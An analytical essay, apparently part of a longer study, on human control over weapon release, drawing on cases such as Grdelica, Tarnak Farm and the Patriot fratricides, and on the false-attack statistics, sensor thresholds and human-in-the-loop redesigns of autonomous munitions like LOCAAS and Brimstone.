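A pilot who can see the target can wait before releasing a bomb. After release, the operator may still be able to steer a laser-guided bomb away, but the distance it can move shrinks quickly as it falls. If a bomb can accelerate sideways at a constant rate *a*, it shifts by ½*at*² in *t* seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of gravity. The bomb could then move 5 metres in the last second, 45 metres in the last three and 125 metres in the last five. A shift of 5 metres would not save a bus, but 125 metres would put the bus well outside a 2,000-pound bomb's 35-metre radius of destruction, though fragments could still reach it. The operator's reaction time reduces *t*.

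Holding fire depends on someone having a doubt and acting on it. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, reconstructed NATO's attacks on vehicles near Djakovica, in Kosovo, on 14 April 1999. The attacks killed some 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. NATO said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but looked military to the naked eye from 15,000 feet. The first bomb fell at about 11:10. At about 12:40, someone questioned whether the convoy was military, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. An order to suspend the attacks followed at about 13:00.

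The committee wrote that the attack ceased as soon as the crews became aware of civilians. This seems generous, since 20 minutes passed between the doubt and the order to stop, and one F-16 was still dropping bombs between 12:35 and 12:45. But the doubt did eventually stop the attack. It arose because someone noticed that the convoy was too long, and a weapon built to recognise vehicles would not necessarily measure the length of a convoy.

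### The train at Grdelica

Two days earlier, an American aircraft had attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia, and both of its bombs hit a passenger train. The ICTY committee reported at least ten deaths, while Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) gives 20. The committee called the bombs laser-guided, but Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a *New York Times* report that the weapon was an AGM-130, which uses satellite guidance to fly towards the target until an operator takes over using a video image. That report fits better with NATO's description of a remotely directed attack.

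General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, showed the video to reporters the next day. He said the operator was concentrating on the aim point on a five-inch screen when the train appeared with less than a second left. By then the weapon was "locked" and the operator could not divert it.

Months later, the German newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* puts it at nearly three times and reports that both NATO and the Pentagon admitted the error. A Pentagon spokesman said that converting the footage had accelerated it, and a NATO officer blamed faulty software that NATO had discovered in October. But NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, told Amnesty International that the tapes were speeded up because analysts had so much footage to watch. None of this shows that anyone meant to deceive the reporters,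 but NATO left the fast version on its website after learning of the error, and the US Air Force saw no reason to publicise the mistake.

The video's speed matters because it affects how long the operator appears to have had to react. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical report, argued that the operator had far more time than NATO had claimed and had aimed at the train deliberately. The committee replied that even on Wenz's estimate the operator probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds. At triple speed, 7 or 8 seconds of footage would run for about two and a half, so the video made the attack look considerably harder to stop than it was. The longer time does not directly contradict Clark, though, because he was describing when the operator noticed the train, which may have been some seconds after it entered the picture.

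The committee rejected the claim that the attack was deliberate. It saw that the cross hairs stayed on the bridge and that the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight. It also saw the aim point drop by a couple of feet in the last few seconds. If the operator made that adjustment, the weapon was still taking commands, which is hard to reconcile with Clark's word "locked". On the illustrative figures above, the operator could have saved the train by reacting with five seconds left, but not by reacting in the last second. Nobody has established when the operator first noticed the train.

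The second bomb is harder to excuse. The crew knew they had hit a train, and they had time to circle back and choose a new aim point at the other end of the bridge, which Wenz estimated was only 50 metres long. Clark said that the operator still believed he had to destroy the bridge, that smoke and cloud hid the bridge, and that the train had slid forward into the path of the bomb. Amnesty International argued that the crew should have stopped, because they knew a train was on the bridge even if they could not see exactly where. The committee was divided over whether the second release was reckless, but agreed that the incident should not be investigated. It relied mainly on public documents, tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest, and spoke to nobody who had taken part, so its findings are weak evidence in the crew's favour.

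In an Australian exercise on the law of war, Giugni (2024) still asks students what could have prevented the attack. Amnesty International suggested that the aircraft or another one could have flown over first to look for trains. Planners could also have tried to find out when trains were due. Either check would have relied much less on one person's reactions in the final seconds.

### Tarnak Farm

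On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16s were returning from a long patrol over Afghanistan when their pilots saw gunfire near Kandahar. It came from Canadian soldiers training on a range at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp. According to the Canadian Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Final Report*, the soldiers' weapons were no threat to aircraft at the height the F-16s were flying. The pilot of the second F-16, Major Harry Schmidt, thought the gunfire was an attack and released a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four soldiers and injured eight.

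The times below come from the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Chronology of Events*.

| Time (GMT) | Event | Seconds from release |
|---|---|---|
| About 21:21 | The pilots see and report ground fire | About −280 |
| 21:23:34 | Schmidt asks to attack with his cannon | −125 |
| 21:23:42 | A controller tells the pilots to stand by | −117 |
| 21:23:45 | The lead pilot reminds Schmidt to make sure the target is not friendly | −114 |
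| 21:25:00 | A controller orders "hold fire" and asks for details | −39 |
| 21:25:04 | Schmidt reports men and artillery, and declares self-defence | −35 |
| 21:25:39 | Schmidt releases the bomb | 0 |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits | +22 |
| 21:26:11 | A controller tells the pilots to disengage, because the troops are friendly | +32 |

The last message came 10 seconds after the bomb hit. If it had come when the bomb was released, the pilots would have had 22 seconds to move the laser spot.

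More time and a closer look help only a pilot who is still willing to change their mind. Schmidt had much of what Ekelhof's pilot lacked. He could see the target area, he had more than four minutes, and two people had told him to be careful. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Detailed Findings* describe an initial failure of perception followed by "hasty, imprudent actions". The board thought expectation played a significant part, since Schmidt identified a group of infantry as an anti-aircraft weapon that did not exist.

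The American finding was harsher. In 2004, Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. Carlson concluded that Schmidt had used self-defence as a pretext to strike what he had rashly decided was an enemy position. Carlson wrote that if Schmidt had felt threatened, he should have taken evasive action and waited at a safe distance for instructions. The two findings are compatible, because a pilot can sincerely believe he is looking at the enemy without believing he has to attack at once.

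The Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Guilty in Soldiers’ Deaths in Afghanistan* reported that Schmidt blamed the "fog of war" and said his superiors had never told him about the exercise. The Canadian board agreed that the pilots did not know about the range. Their squadron's planning process had filtered out information that might have prevented the attack, and the crew of the radar aircraft directing them did not know about the range either. So the controller was right to order "hold fire" without knowing who was on the ground, because waiting was safer while nobody knew.

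### Control spread over many people

Ekelhof (2018) concludes in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that it is a mistake to look for human control only at the moment of release. The paper follows a NATO target through the whole process, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Governments first set broad aims and approve categories of target. A commander turns these into military tasks. Staff then analyse, check, nominate and rank individual targets, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use, and specialists match a weapon to each target. Ekelhof reports that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90% of targeting work. In her view, all these people and the crew share control, and the right question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

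This is a convincing description of planned strikes, and it explains why the F-16 pilot's small role need not mean that nobody exercised judgement. But when many people share a judgement, it can happen that none of them takes responsibility for it. The lawyer may assess a description that an analyst wrote, the commander may rely on both, and the pilot relies on all three. If the analyst was wrong about the building, the others may all have done their jobs properly and still approved an attack on the wrong people.

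The value of several checks depends on how independent they are. Suppose three people each have a 10% chance of missing a mistake. If they use separate information and miss things independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all read the same mistaken description, the second and third checks may add almost nothing. Before the B-52 strike of 5 December 2001, comparing the controller's coordinates with his position would have been an independent check, unlike rereading them.

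Dividing the work among many people also does not settle who is responsible for the result. In the Tarnak Farm case, the Canadian board found faults in planning and in the flow of information, but placed the proximate fault on the two pilots. In the Grdelica case, the ICTY committee found no grounds to investigate the crew or anyone above them. Ekelhof's account shows who contributes to an attack, but an organisation could fit her description even if each member assumed that someone else had checked the crucial fact.

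Distributed control therefore seems adequate only if, for each fact that makes an attack lawful, a particular person has the duty to check it, the information to do so and the power to stop the attack. In Ekelhof's example, staff have established what the compound is and estimated the likely harm. She mentions nobody whose job is to confirm shortly before release that both findings still hold, and at Korisa they apparently did not. Someone watching a live picture, with a radio link to the crew, could do this and give the pilot above the cloud a reason to hold fire if something had changed.

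## What a weapon decides from its own sensors

A searching munition with no radio link cannot receive a call to hold fire, and its software can check only what its sensors measure. How often it attacks the right target depends partly on the quality of its sensors and software and partly on how many other vehicles are in the area.

### From detection to attack

As the munition flies its search pattern, its seeker scans a strip of ground. The software first discards whatever plainly isn't a vehicle, such as trees and rocks. It looks more closely at what is left, discards more, sorts the remaining objects into broad classes and compares each one with stored features of particular targets. Kosan (2001) describes this sequence in *United States Air Force Precision Engagement against Mobile Targets*. He was a US Air Force major who had worked on weapons for the F-15E, and he wrote when the service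 was putting most of its research money for such weapons into autonomous ones. In simplified terms, the last comparison produces a score for how closely the object matches. If the score reaches a threshold, the munition attacks; otherwise it flies on.

The stored features can come from a library of templates, which are records of how each target appears to the sensor. The library has to be enormous, because the same lorry gives a different image from another angle or in different weather. Another method stores the target's shape and calculates how it should appear under current conditions. More recent software learns from large numbers of example images. With any of these methods, the munition can reliably recognise only what its designers foresaw or their examples included.

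The sensor limits the data the software can compare. A passive infrared seeker forms an image from heat, which changes with the season, time of day, cloud cover and how long the sun has been on the vehicle. Laser radar (LADAR) sweeps a laser beam over the ground and measures the distance to each point, which gives a three-dimensional shape with details down to about six inches. It works equally well on hot and cold vehicles, but heavy moisture in the air weakens the beam. Millimetre-wave radar works better in bad weather, but its picture is coarser and degrades in cluttered surroundings.

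An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory told Kosan that one seeker, which used a type of imaging radar, could not distinguish a mobile missile launcher from a school bus. The programme had mainly aimed at large fixed targets, and Kosan reports that seekers of this type resolved details no finer than about ten feet. At that resolution, a 40-foot bus and a launcher of the same length both appear as a row of about four dots. No threshold could have separated the two, because the image lacked the necessary detail.

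### Tank-like objects and lawful targets

Kosan describes five levels at which a sensor may tell objects apart. Detection separates possible targets from the background. Classification separates a vehicle from a building or an aircraft, and recognition separates a tank from an armoured personnel carrier. Identification gives the model, such as a T-72 tank. Characterisation adds physical detail, for example that an aircraft is carrying air-to-air missiles.

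All five levels describe physical objects, but whether an object is a lawful target depends on facts that may leave no physical trace. A T-72 is usually a lawful target because civilians rarely drive tanks, but a particular one may belong to an ally, or its crew may be trying to surrender, in which case the law forbids attacking them. A lorry's physical type is a much less reliable guide to its legal status. Even a perfect sensor would classify the army lorry carrying shells and the village's flour lorry the same way. Proportionality is harder still to assess, because it depends on military advantage, which no sensor measures.

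*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) uses a "confusion matrix", a table of the chance that a munition will declare each kind of object to be each kind of target. The columns list the objects it may encounter, including things that aren't targets, and the rows list what it can declare. If the software has no template for ambulances, it must classify each one it encounters as either a target or clutter. Designers can add templates for things they want the munition to spare. This helps if an ambulance has a distinctive shape, but a sensor that measures only shape won't detect a red cross painted on an ordinary van.

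Someone therefore has to judge before launch that anything on this road that matches the template will be a lawful target. Kosan thought relying on that judgement was unsafe where soldiers and civilians mixed, because the autonomous munitions then in development could not tell the two apart at all. He admitted that a person watching through a weapon's camera also had limited ability to distinguish them, but that person could notice a crowd or a market and wonder why it was there.

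### How many attacks are correct

Raising the score threshold for an attack makes the munition fail to attack more real targets that are partly hidden or at an awkward angle, while lowering it leads to more attacks on things that only resemble a target. These mistaken attacks are called false target attacks. No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error unless every target scores higher than every other vehicle.

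Suppose, using invented figures, that a munition has a 90% chance of attacking each real target it examines and a 5% chance of attacking each civilian lorry. If a road has 4 targets and 40 civilian lorries, and enough of these munitions search it to examine every vehicle, they will on average attack 3.6 targets and 2 lorries, so about 64% of their attacks will be correct. On a road with 1 target and 100 lorries, they will on average attack 0.9 targets and 5 lorries, so only about 15% will be correct.

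The sensor and the threshold are the same on both roads. A maker could truthfully advertise the munition as 90% reliable against targets and 95% reliable against lorries, but on the second road it would still hit civilians in more than five attacks out of six. A single munition does slightly better than these averages because it destroys itself in its first attack and so can't hit several lorries. If it meets the vehicles in random order, the chance that its one attack is correct is about 68% on the first road and 18% on the second.

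Improving the chance of recognising a real target would hardly help. Even if it were 100%, only one attack in six on the second road would be correct. For nine attacks in ten to be correct with recognition still at 90%, the chance of attacking a civilian lorry would have to fall from 5% to 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 encounters with civilian lorries without a single mistake, and those lorries would have to be typical of the ones on the road.

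Jacques expresses the same idea per square kilometre. A false target is an object similar enough to a real one in size or shape that the software can misidentify it. His false target attack rate is the number of false targets in each square kilometre multiplied by the chance of attacking any one of them. The rate therefore depends on both the munition and the place. Jacques points out that it would be much lower when the target is a missile launcher in the desert than when it is a command van near a motorway junction.

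Multiplying the rate by the area searched gives λ, the expected number of false attacks. If false targets are scattered at random and the munition judges each one independently, the number of false attacks follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−λ). In the example of the two roads, λ is 2 for the first and 5 for the second, so the chance of examining every lorry without a false attack is about 14% and 0.7% respectively. In one of Jacques's examples, the munition searches 50 square kilometres. A rate of one false attack per 100 square kilometres gives λ = 0.5 and a 61% chance of no false attack. At ten times that rate, the chance falls to 0.7%. Doubling the area squares the chance of no false attack, so 61% becomes 37%. Limits on a munition's flight time and search box therefore matter a great deal for safety, even though they don't improve the sensor.

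False attacks are less independent in real traffic than the formula assumes, because lorries travel in groups and the software misidentifies vehicles of the same model in the same way. For a given λ, this bunching makes a search with no false attacks more likely, but if several munitions are involved, it also makes several false attacks in one search more likely, so a planner cannot judge how likely either outcome is from the average alone.

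### A second sensor as a check

Requiring a second munition to confirm the first one's finding before either attacks can reduce false attacks. Jacques simulated this with two munitions following the same path in search of one target. At a rate of 0.05 false attacks per square kilometre, and with warheads that destroyed the target 80% of the time, requiring confirmation raised the chance of success from about 20% to 49%. At a tenth of that rate, it lowered the chance of success from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes failed to confirm a real target.

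These results assume that the two munitions make mistakes independently, and Jacques shows why they often won't. In another example, 60% of the false targets have a 5% chance of fooling the sensor, 10% have a 10% chance and 30% have a 20% chance, for an average of 10%. But an object that has already fooled one munition is probably one of the more deceptive ones, so the chance that it will fool a second rises to 14.5%. Both munitions will be wrong about a false target 1.45% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Real correlations could be stronger, since two identical sensors approaching a bus from the same direction receive nearly the same image. Jacques recommends sending munitions in from different directions.

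A person can be a more independent check. Someone looking at a camera image of an object flagged by radar may notice that it has a bus's windows or that children are getting off it, which a second radar would miss. This check is weaker if the munition sends only its own coarse image, or if the software has already labelled the image "missile launcher" and the operator has learned to trust the label.

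### Who chooses the threshold

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, treat the threshold as something to optimise. They describe a sensor by the formula

f = p / (c − (c − 1)p)

where p is the chance of recognising a real target, f is the chance of mistaking a false target for a real one, and c measures how good the sensor and software are. With c = 1, f equals p, and the munition is only guessing. They use c = 100 for a single munition that is looking for one real target on a path that takes it past an average of 25 false ones. The middle two rows of the table are their results, and the other two follow from their formulas.

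| Chance of recognising a real target (p) | Chance of mistaking a false target (f) | Munition attacks the real target | Munition attacks a false target | Munition attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.5% | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 56% | 1.3% | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| 72% | 2.5% | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 38% | 61% | 1% |

A munition with a threshold low enough to recognise 90% of real targets hits the real target less often than one with a stricter threshold, because it has usually destroyed itself on something else first. An air force that cared only about hitting the target would therefore choose a threshold that recognises 72% of real targets (p = 72%) and accept a 32% chance of a false attack. Reducing that chance to 20% lowers the chance of hitting the target by only about five percentage points, but reducing it from 20% to 10% lowers the chance of a hit by another sixteen.

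There is no technical answer to how low the number of false attacks in the table should be. Kish and colleagues leave the limit to "the designer or mission planner" and remark that avoiding false attacks is crucial if the people who fight are to accept autonomous munitions. Their model counts all false attacks alike, whether the munition hits a burnt-out lorry or a bus. Jacques's larger confusion matrix can treat civilian vehicles as a separate category, which lets planners estimate the harm to them, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. That decision is a large part of the judgement the law requires of an attacker, and here someone makes it before the flight by entering a number that the pilot who releases the munition may not know.

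The paper also considers a threshold that changes during the flight. With no limit on false attacks, the best strategy was to start out selective and become less so, ending with what the paper calls a "go for broke" tactic. This makes sense if an unused munition is worthless, because near the end of the search there is little left to save it for. The improvement over the best fixed threshold was at most 3.4%. That seems too small to justify a changing threshold, because the chance of attacking any particular lorry would then depend on whether the munition reached it early or late in the search, and a commander would find the weapon much harder to predict.

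### Tests, decoys and disguise

The best test results in Kosan's thesis are for a LADAR seeker of the kind that the searching munition LOCAAS used. According to a 1995 report by the Air Force's scientific advisers, in flight tests it had a 99% chance of detecting mobile or movable targets and a 95% chance of classifying them as it flew. The seeker also worked through light rain, most fog and smoke, and camouflage nets. These success rates against real targets were impressive for the time, but they don't measure how often the seeker would have mistaken a civilian lorry for a target, which matters more on a busy road.

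Test conditions also tend to be easier than those in war. Kosan lists factors that make recognition harder in practice, such as objects that hide part of the vehicle, materials that absorb radar waves, and differences between vehicles of the same class. Even turning the turret changes a tank's outline. A seeker that scores 95% against tanks on a test range could, with the same software, do much worse when those tanks are behind a wall and have branches tied to them.

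An enemy will also try to deceive the sensor. LADAR measures shape, so a wooden tank with the right dimensions ought to be a good decoy for it, while a decoy for an infrared seeker would have to be warm. Combining two kinds of sensor adds size and cost but makes a munition harder to fool, which is one reason the Air Force was working on a combined LADAR and millimetre-wave seeker.

Disguise is more dangerous to civilians than a decoy in an empty field, which mostly wastes a munition. If soldiers move their rockets in ordinary lorries, a munition with strict templates will fail to identify them. The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold for a match or add ordinary lorries to the library, but either change makes real civilian lorries more likely to match. A person would face the same problem but could use clues that no template contains, such as where the lorry came from or who loaded it.

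Software has advanced a long way since these tests, so their percentages are a poor guide to how well or how badly a munition built today would perform. Even with better software, a smaller share of a munition's attacks will be correct as the ratio of civilian vehicles to targets rises, and each new disguise or landscape can change its rates from those measured on a test range.

### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon

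The CBU-105, or Sensor Fuzed Weapon, limits the problem by searching only a small area that people have chosen. It releases ten canisters that descend by parachute, carrying 40 submunitions that the maker, Textron, calls "skeet". A skeet that finds a target explodes above it and fires a jet of metal downwards. Any that find nothing should destroy or deactivate themselves.

The weapon was first used in combat in Iraq in 2003, apparently on a very small scale, and much of the public evidence about its performance comes from the later war in Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) documents at least six air strikes in which the Saudi-led coalition used the weapon there in 2015 and 2016. In three of the strikes, canisters landed with submunitions still attached. Two of the strikes injured civilians, including a woman and two children in their homes in the port of Hodaida.

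The United States claimed that fewer than 1% of the submunitions failed, as Human Rights Watch noted in 2016. After the strike near a cement factory at Amran on 15 February 2016, workers photographed three canisters with a total of eight submunitions still attached. At a 1% failure rate, eight failures would imply 800 submunitions, the contents of 20 weapons, which would have cost about $7 million at the price Saudi Arabia paid, but a witness described seeing a single bomb open. The 1% figure is hard to believe for that strike, though one faulty batch could produce a cluster of failures without proving the average wrong. The American export rule also counts only submunitions that fail after arming, which may exclude those that never left their canister.

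These were mechanical failures, so they are weak evidence of whether the sensors could recognise a tank. A Textron spokesman said that the weapons "are made to target armored-vehicles" and are not meant for people, but Human Rights Watch found no sign of armoured vehicles, intact or destroyed, at any of the sites it documented. Witnesses at Amran saw some submunitions explode in the air and others on hitting the mountainside. Those that exploded in the air may have destroyed themselves as designed after finding no target, or they may have fired at something that resembled one. In either case, a sensor built to pick out tanks gave little protection to people living near a place that apparently had none.

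The United States required human judgement before any attack. Because of the danger to civilians, a policy that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, issued in June 2008 required countries buying American cluster munitions to use them only against clearly defined military targets and never where civilians were known to be present or normally lived. The buyer's commanders and crews were supposed to make that judgement, but in Yemen they seem to have exercised too little of it. Textron's spokesman divided responsibility in a similar way when he said, "We're not in the plane dropping the bomb." Human Rights Watch wanted the United States to stop making and exporting the weapon and to join the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions; it did not ask for closer human control.

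### LOCAAS

LOCAAS relied on its sensors much more than the Sensor Fuzed Weapon did, because it searched a far larger area and might be sent there without anyone having seen a target. It weighed about 85 pounds and had a small jet engine and a LADAR seeker. Four of them were supposed to search 100 square nautical miles, or about 340 square kilometres, in half an hour. Each would fire its warhead as a long rod, a slug or a spray of fragments, depending on how its software classified the target. The Air Force hoped to pay $30,000 apiece.

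Kosan was one of the early critics of relying on such weapons. He accepted that the Air Force should continue the research, but doubted that it would produce a working weapon before 2010. In the meantime, he wanted something with a "man in the loop". He proposed a weapon that sent video back to an operator and could circle, make another pass or replay the pictures. Each would cost about $200,000. He argued that a person would make fewer mistakes where civilians were near. Human guidance could not promise complete accuracy, he wrote, "but it does provide 100 percent accountability", which he argued the public would demand for any mistakes that still happened.

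The first argument is better than the second. Kosan cited the AGM-130, which reportedly hit the train at Grdelica, as one of the existing weapons with a person in the loop. A person did guide it, yet the tribunal's committee advised against an investigation. Having a human operator makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. The attack also supports Kosan's request for a weapon that can circle and make another pass, because the operator had only seconds to react.

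It is less clear who first demanded an operator for LOCAAS itself. The U.S. Air Force's *Conventional Weapons Technology*, a budget request from February 2002, includes money to design a radio link for the munition. The link's stated purposes were to help several munitions attack together and to report damage. The request does not mention letting a person approve or stop an attack. The programme had support in Congress, which had added $3.8 million for 2002. Yet Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the future of the Air Force's leading munitions project might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop" capability.

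According to the reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, the munition searched for and destroyed a target on its own in a full test in March 2003. Lockheed Martin later added a two-way satellite link, because in many situations commanders would not want a weapon that attacked without any chance for a human to intervene. This fits Work's account of doubts among the Defense Department's leaders, so the pressure for the link probably came from the people who would have had to approve the weapon's use. Those leaders worried most about long or wide searches, which are also where the false-attack calculations are least favourable.

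The link worked, at least in demonstrations. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a test in Florida in which a LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searched a planned area and reported the targets it identified. The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied an operator for the test. Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006), in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system*, report that the operator could redirect a munition after release, and that one person could monitor and control several at once. They also saw a use for the munitions as scouts that send back information as they search.

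An operator in the loop must approve each attack, so the munition will not attack the lorry if the operator stays silent or the link breaks. An operator on the loop can redirect the munition but does not have to approve its attack, so the lorry's survival may depend on whether that person was looking at another munition's picture at the time. A satellite link makes either arrangement possible. The choice matters most if an enemy jams the link, because the designers must have decided beforehand what the munition will do without it. This problem never arose for LOCAAS in war. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records that the programme was cancelled.

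### Brimstone

After the British Brimstone missile entered service, its operators found that they could hardly use it. Britain had designed it to attack large formations of enemy tanks. A Tornado aircraft could fire several of the 50-kilogram missiles at once, and each would use millimetre-wave radar to find a target without further help from the crew. According to CSIS, a research institute in Washington, the missile joined the Royal Air Force's arsenal in March 2005, when British forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan who had no tank formations.

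Defense Media Network, a trade publication, explains the difficulty by saying that a school bus full of children and a pickup full of insurgents look much the same on the missile's radar. This probably exaggerates the physical similarity, but the general point holds. In a tank battle, most large metal vehicles in the target area would be lawful targets, so a radar that found them reliably was enough. On an Afghan road, most vehicles belonged to civilians. The radar worked as well as before, but conditions had changed from something like the first road in the illustrative example to something worse than the second.

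The Royal Air Force asked for the human role in 2007, when it issued an urgent operational requirement, a British procedure for buying equipment quickly for a current war, to add a laser seeker. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the "man-in-the-loop" function would reduce the risk of mistaken targets and of harm to civilians. FlightGlobal (2011) later reported that the radar seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement and that the laser gave crews the positive identification they needed. Defense Media Network adds that the rules required a person to watch the attack until impact.

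The new laser seeker fitted in the missile's nose alongside the radar. A crew could now choose one pickup with the laser and divert the missile if children appeared, while the radar could still help it follow a fast vehicle through traffic. The crew decided which vehicle to attack and left the steering to the sensors, which were better at it. FlightGlobal dates the first combat use to Afghanistan in 2008, but its own earlier report put the Tornados' arrival there in early 2009.

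MBDA, the maker, claimed a mission success rate above 98% for the modified missile in Afghanistan and Libya. MBDA has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure, and "success" could mean that the missile hit what the crew chose, whether or not they chose well. Even if the figure is right, it describes people and sensors working together, so it isn't evidence of how well the original radar would have done by itself.

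The modified missile can still find its own targets. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists three modes: laser guidance for stationary targets that reflect little radar, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget against several targets at once. Either a person or the missile's radar can therefore select the vehicle, depending on the mode, and whoever writes the rules of engagement decides when crews may use each one.

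## When a person cannot review the weapon's decision in time

The Royal Air Force could give its crews back the choice of vehicle because they usually had time to look at a pickup on an Afghan road. Thomas Adams (2001), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, predicted in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that people would no longer have this time. Writing in the Army War College's journal, *Parameters*, he thought that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct and would work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention", which would leave people with little more than the decision to start.

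The argument starts from the claim that weapons will sense, choose and strike faster than anyone can follow, and will outnumber the people available to watch them. Small weapons make this worse because they have little room for a radio and are cheap enough to launch in large numbers. The argument also assumes that a force whose weapons wait for people will lose to one whose weapons don't. Saxon (2026) repeats a version of this premise that he first published in 2015, writing that once one side has chosen full autonomy, machines that wait for people may be "hopelessly outmaneuvered and quickly destroyed". He concludes that the only real decision left might be whether to use autonomous machines at all, though he concedes that this premise is an assumption.

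This is plausible as a forecast of what armies will do. But it isn't a reason for letting machines decide unless the force has to use the weapon under those conditions. The argument also treats speed, a broken radio link and a shortage of people as one problem, although they have different remedies.

### How long a review takes

A person can review a weapon's choice only if the picture reaches them, they judge it, their command gets back and the weapon turns away, all before impact. If the weapon recognises an object at distance d and flies towards it at speed v, the condition is:

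sending + judging + returning + turning away < d / v

A weapon that recognises an object at 1,500 metres while flying at 100 metres per second, a little faster than LOCAAS averaged in its Florida test, will reach it in 15 seconds. If the link takes one second each way and the weapon needs five seconds to move 125 metres aside, as in the earlier illustration of a falling bomb, the reviewer has eight seconds to decide. The table shows the time left at other distances and speeds, with the same allowances.

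| Distance at recognition | Speed | Time to impact | Time left for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 50 m/s | 30 s | 23 s |
| 1,500 m | 100 m/s | 15 s | 8 s |
| 1,500 m | 300 m/s | 5 s | None |
| 700 m | 100 m/s | 7 s | None |

A person who has seconds to review a weapon's decision can catch only the mistakes visible in the image. Eight seconds is long enough to notice a school bus and press a button, but not to find out who owns a lorry. Information that isn't in the image can take minutes to arrive, as it did at Tarnak Farm, where about five minutes passed between the pilots' first report of gunfire and the message that the troops were friendly.

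The limit applies to a weapon that flies straight at whatever it recognises. A weapon that can circle, as Kosan wanted, can wait for an answer until it runs low on fuel or the target disappears. The weapon's designers therefore partly determine how much time people have, and may have accepted less time in exchange for a smaller airframe or a lower price.

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon's submunitions fire as soon as they detect a vehicle. Each fires a jet of metal at roughly 2,000 metres per second, which covers 50 metres in a fortieth of a second, about a tenth of the time a person needs to react to a light. Nobody can review an individual shot, though the crew can review the group of vehicles before releasing the dispenser.

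### Speed

Defences against missiles have some of the shortest deadlines, because a ship's crew can't delay the attack. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, which is too little time for a person to review each shot. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden dissertation, quotes the US Navy's description of its Phalanx gun as able to search for, detect and evaluate threats autonomously. The risk to anyone else is fairly low, since few civilian objects fly at a warship as a missile does and the crew can leave the gun's automatic mode off until they expect an attack.

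The US Army's Patriot also has to stop fast missiles, but in airspace that friendly aircraft use. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot for the army, drew on these incidents in *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security.

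Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radar. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not reply, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is four times as long as the weapon in the example takes to arrive, so speed is only part of the explanation. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace, so the crew had almost no independent information to check the software's classification against.

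Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, says that in the F/A-18 case the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, readying them was enough to fire them. In that mode, the order was the decision to attack, though the officer may have thought of it as preparation.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The task force wanted more operator oversight. Hawley made a similar diagnosis but put more weight on training, because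 an operator who has learned mainly to react quickly and trust the system is poorly prepared to overrule it.

People can also misread correct data from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a military code and a descent towards the ship. The navy's inquiry attributed the misreading to stress and to an expectation of attack, which led people to interpret the data to fit what they already believed. The captain had a little under four minutes between first hearing of the possible threat and making his decision. More time might have helped, and so might having someone outside the discussion recheck the altitude on the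 screen.

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and isn't affected by fear. The Vincennes is good evidence for that complaint, and *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014) adds another case. In April 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had looked at the helicopters and mistaken them for Soviet-made Hinds. The crew of the radar aircraft directing them knew that friendly helicopters were in the area but didn't tell them.

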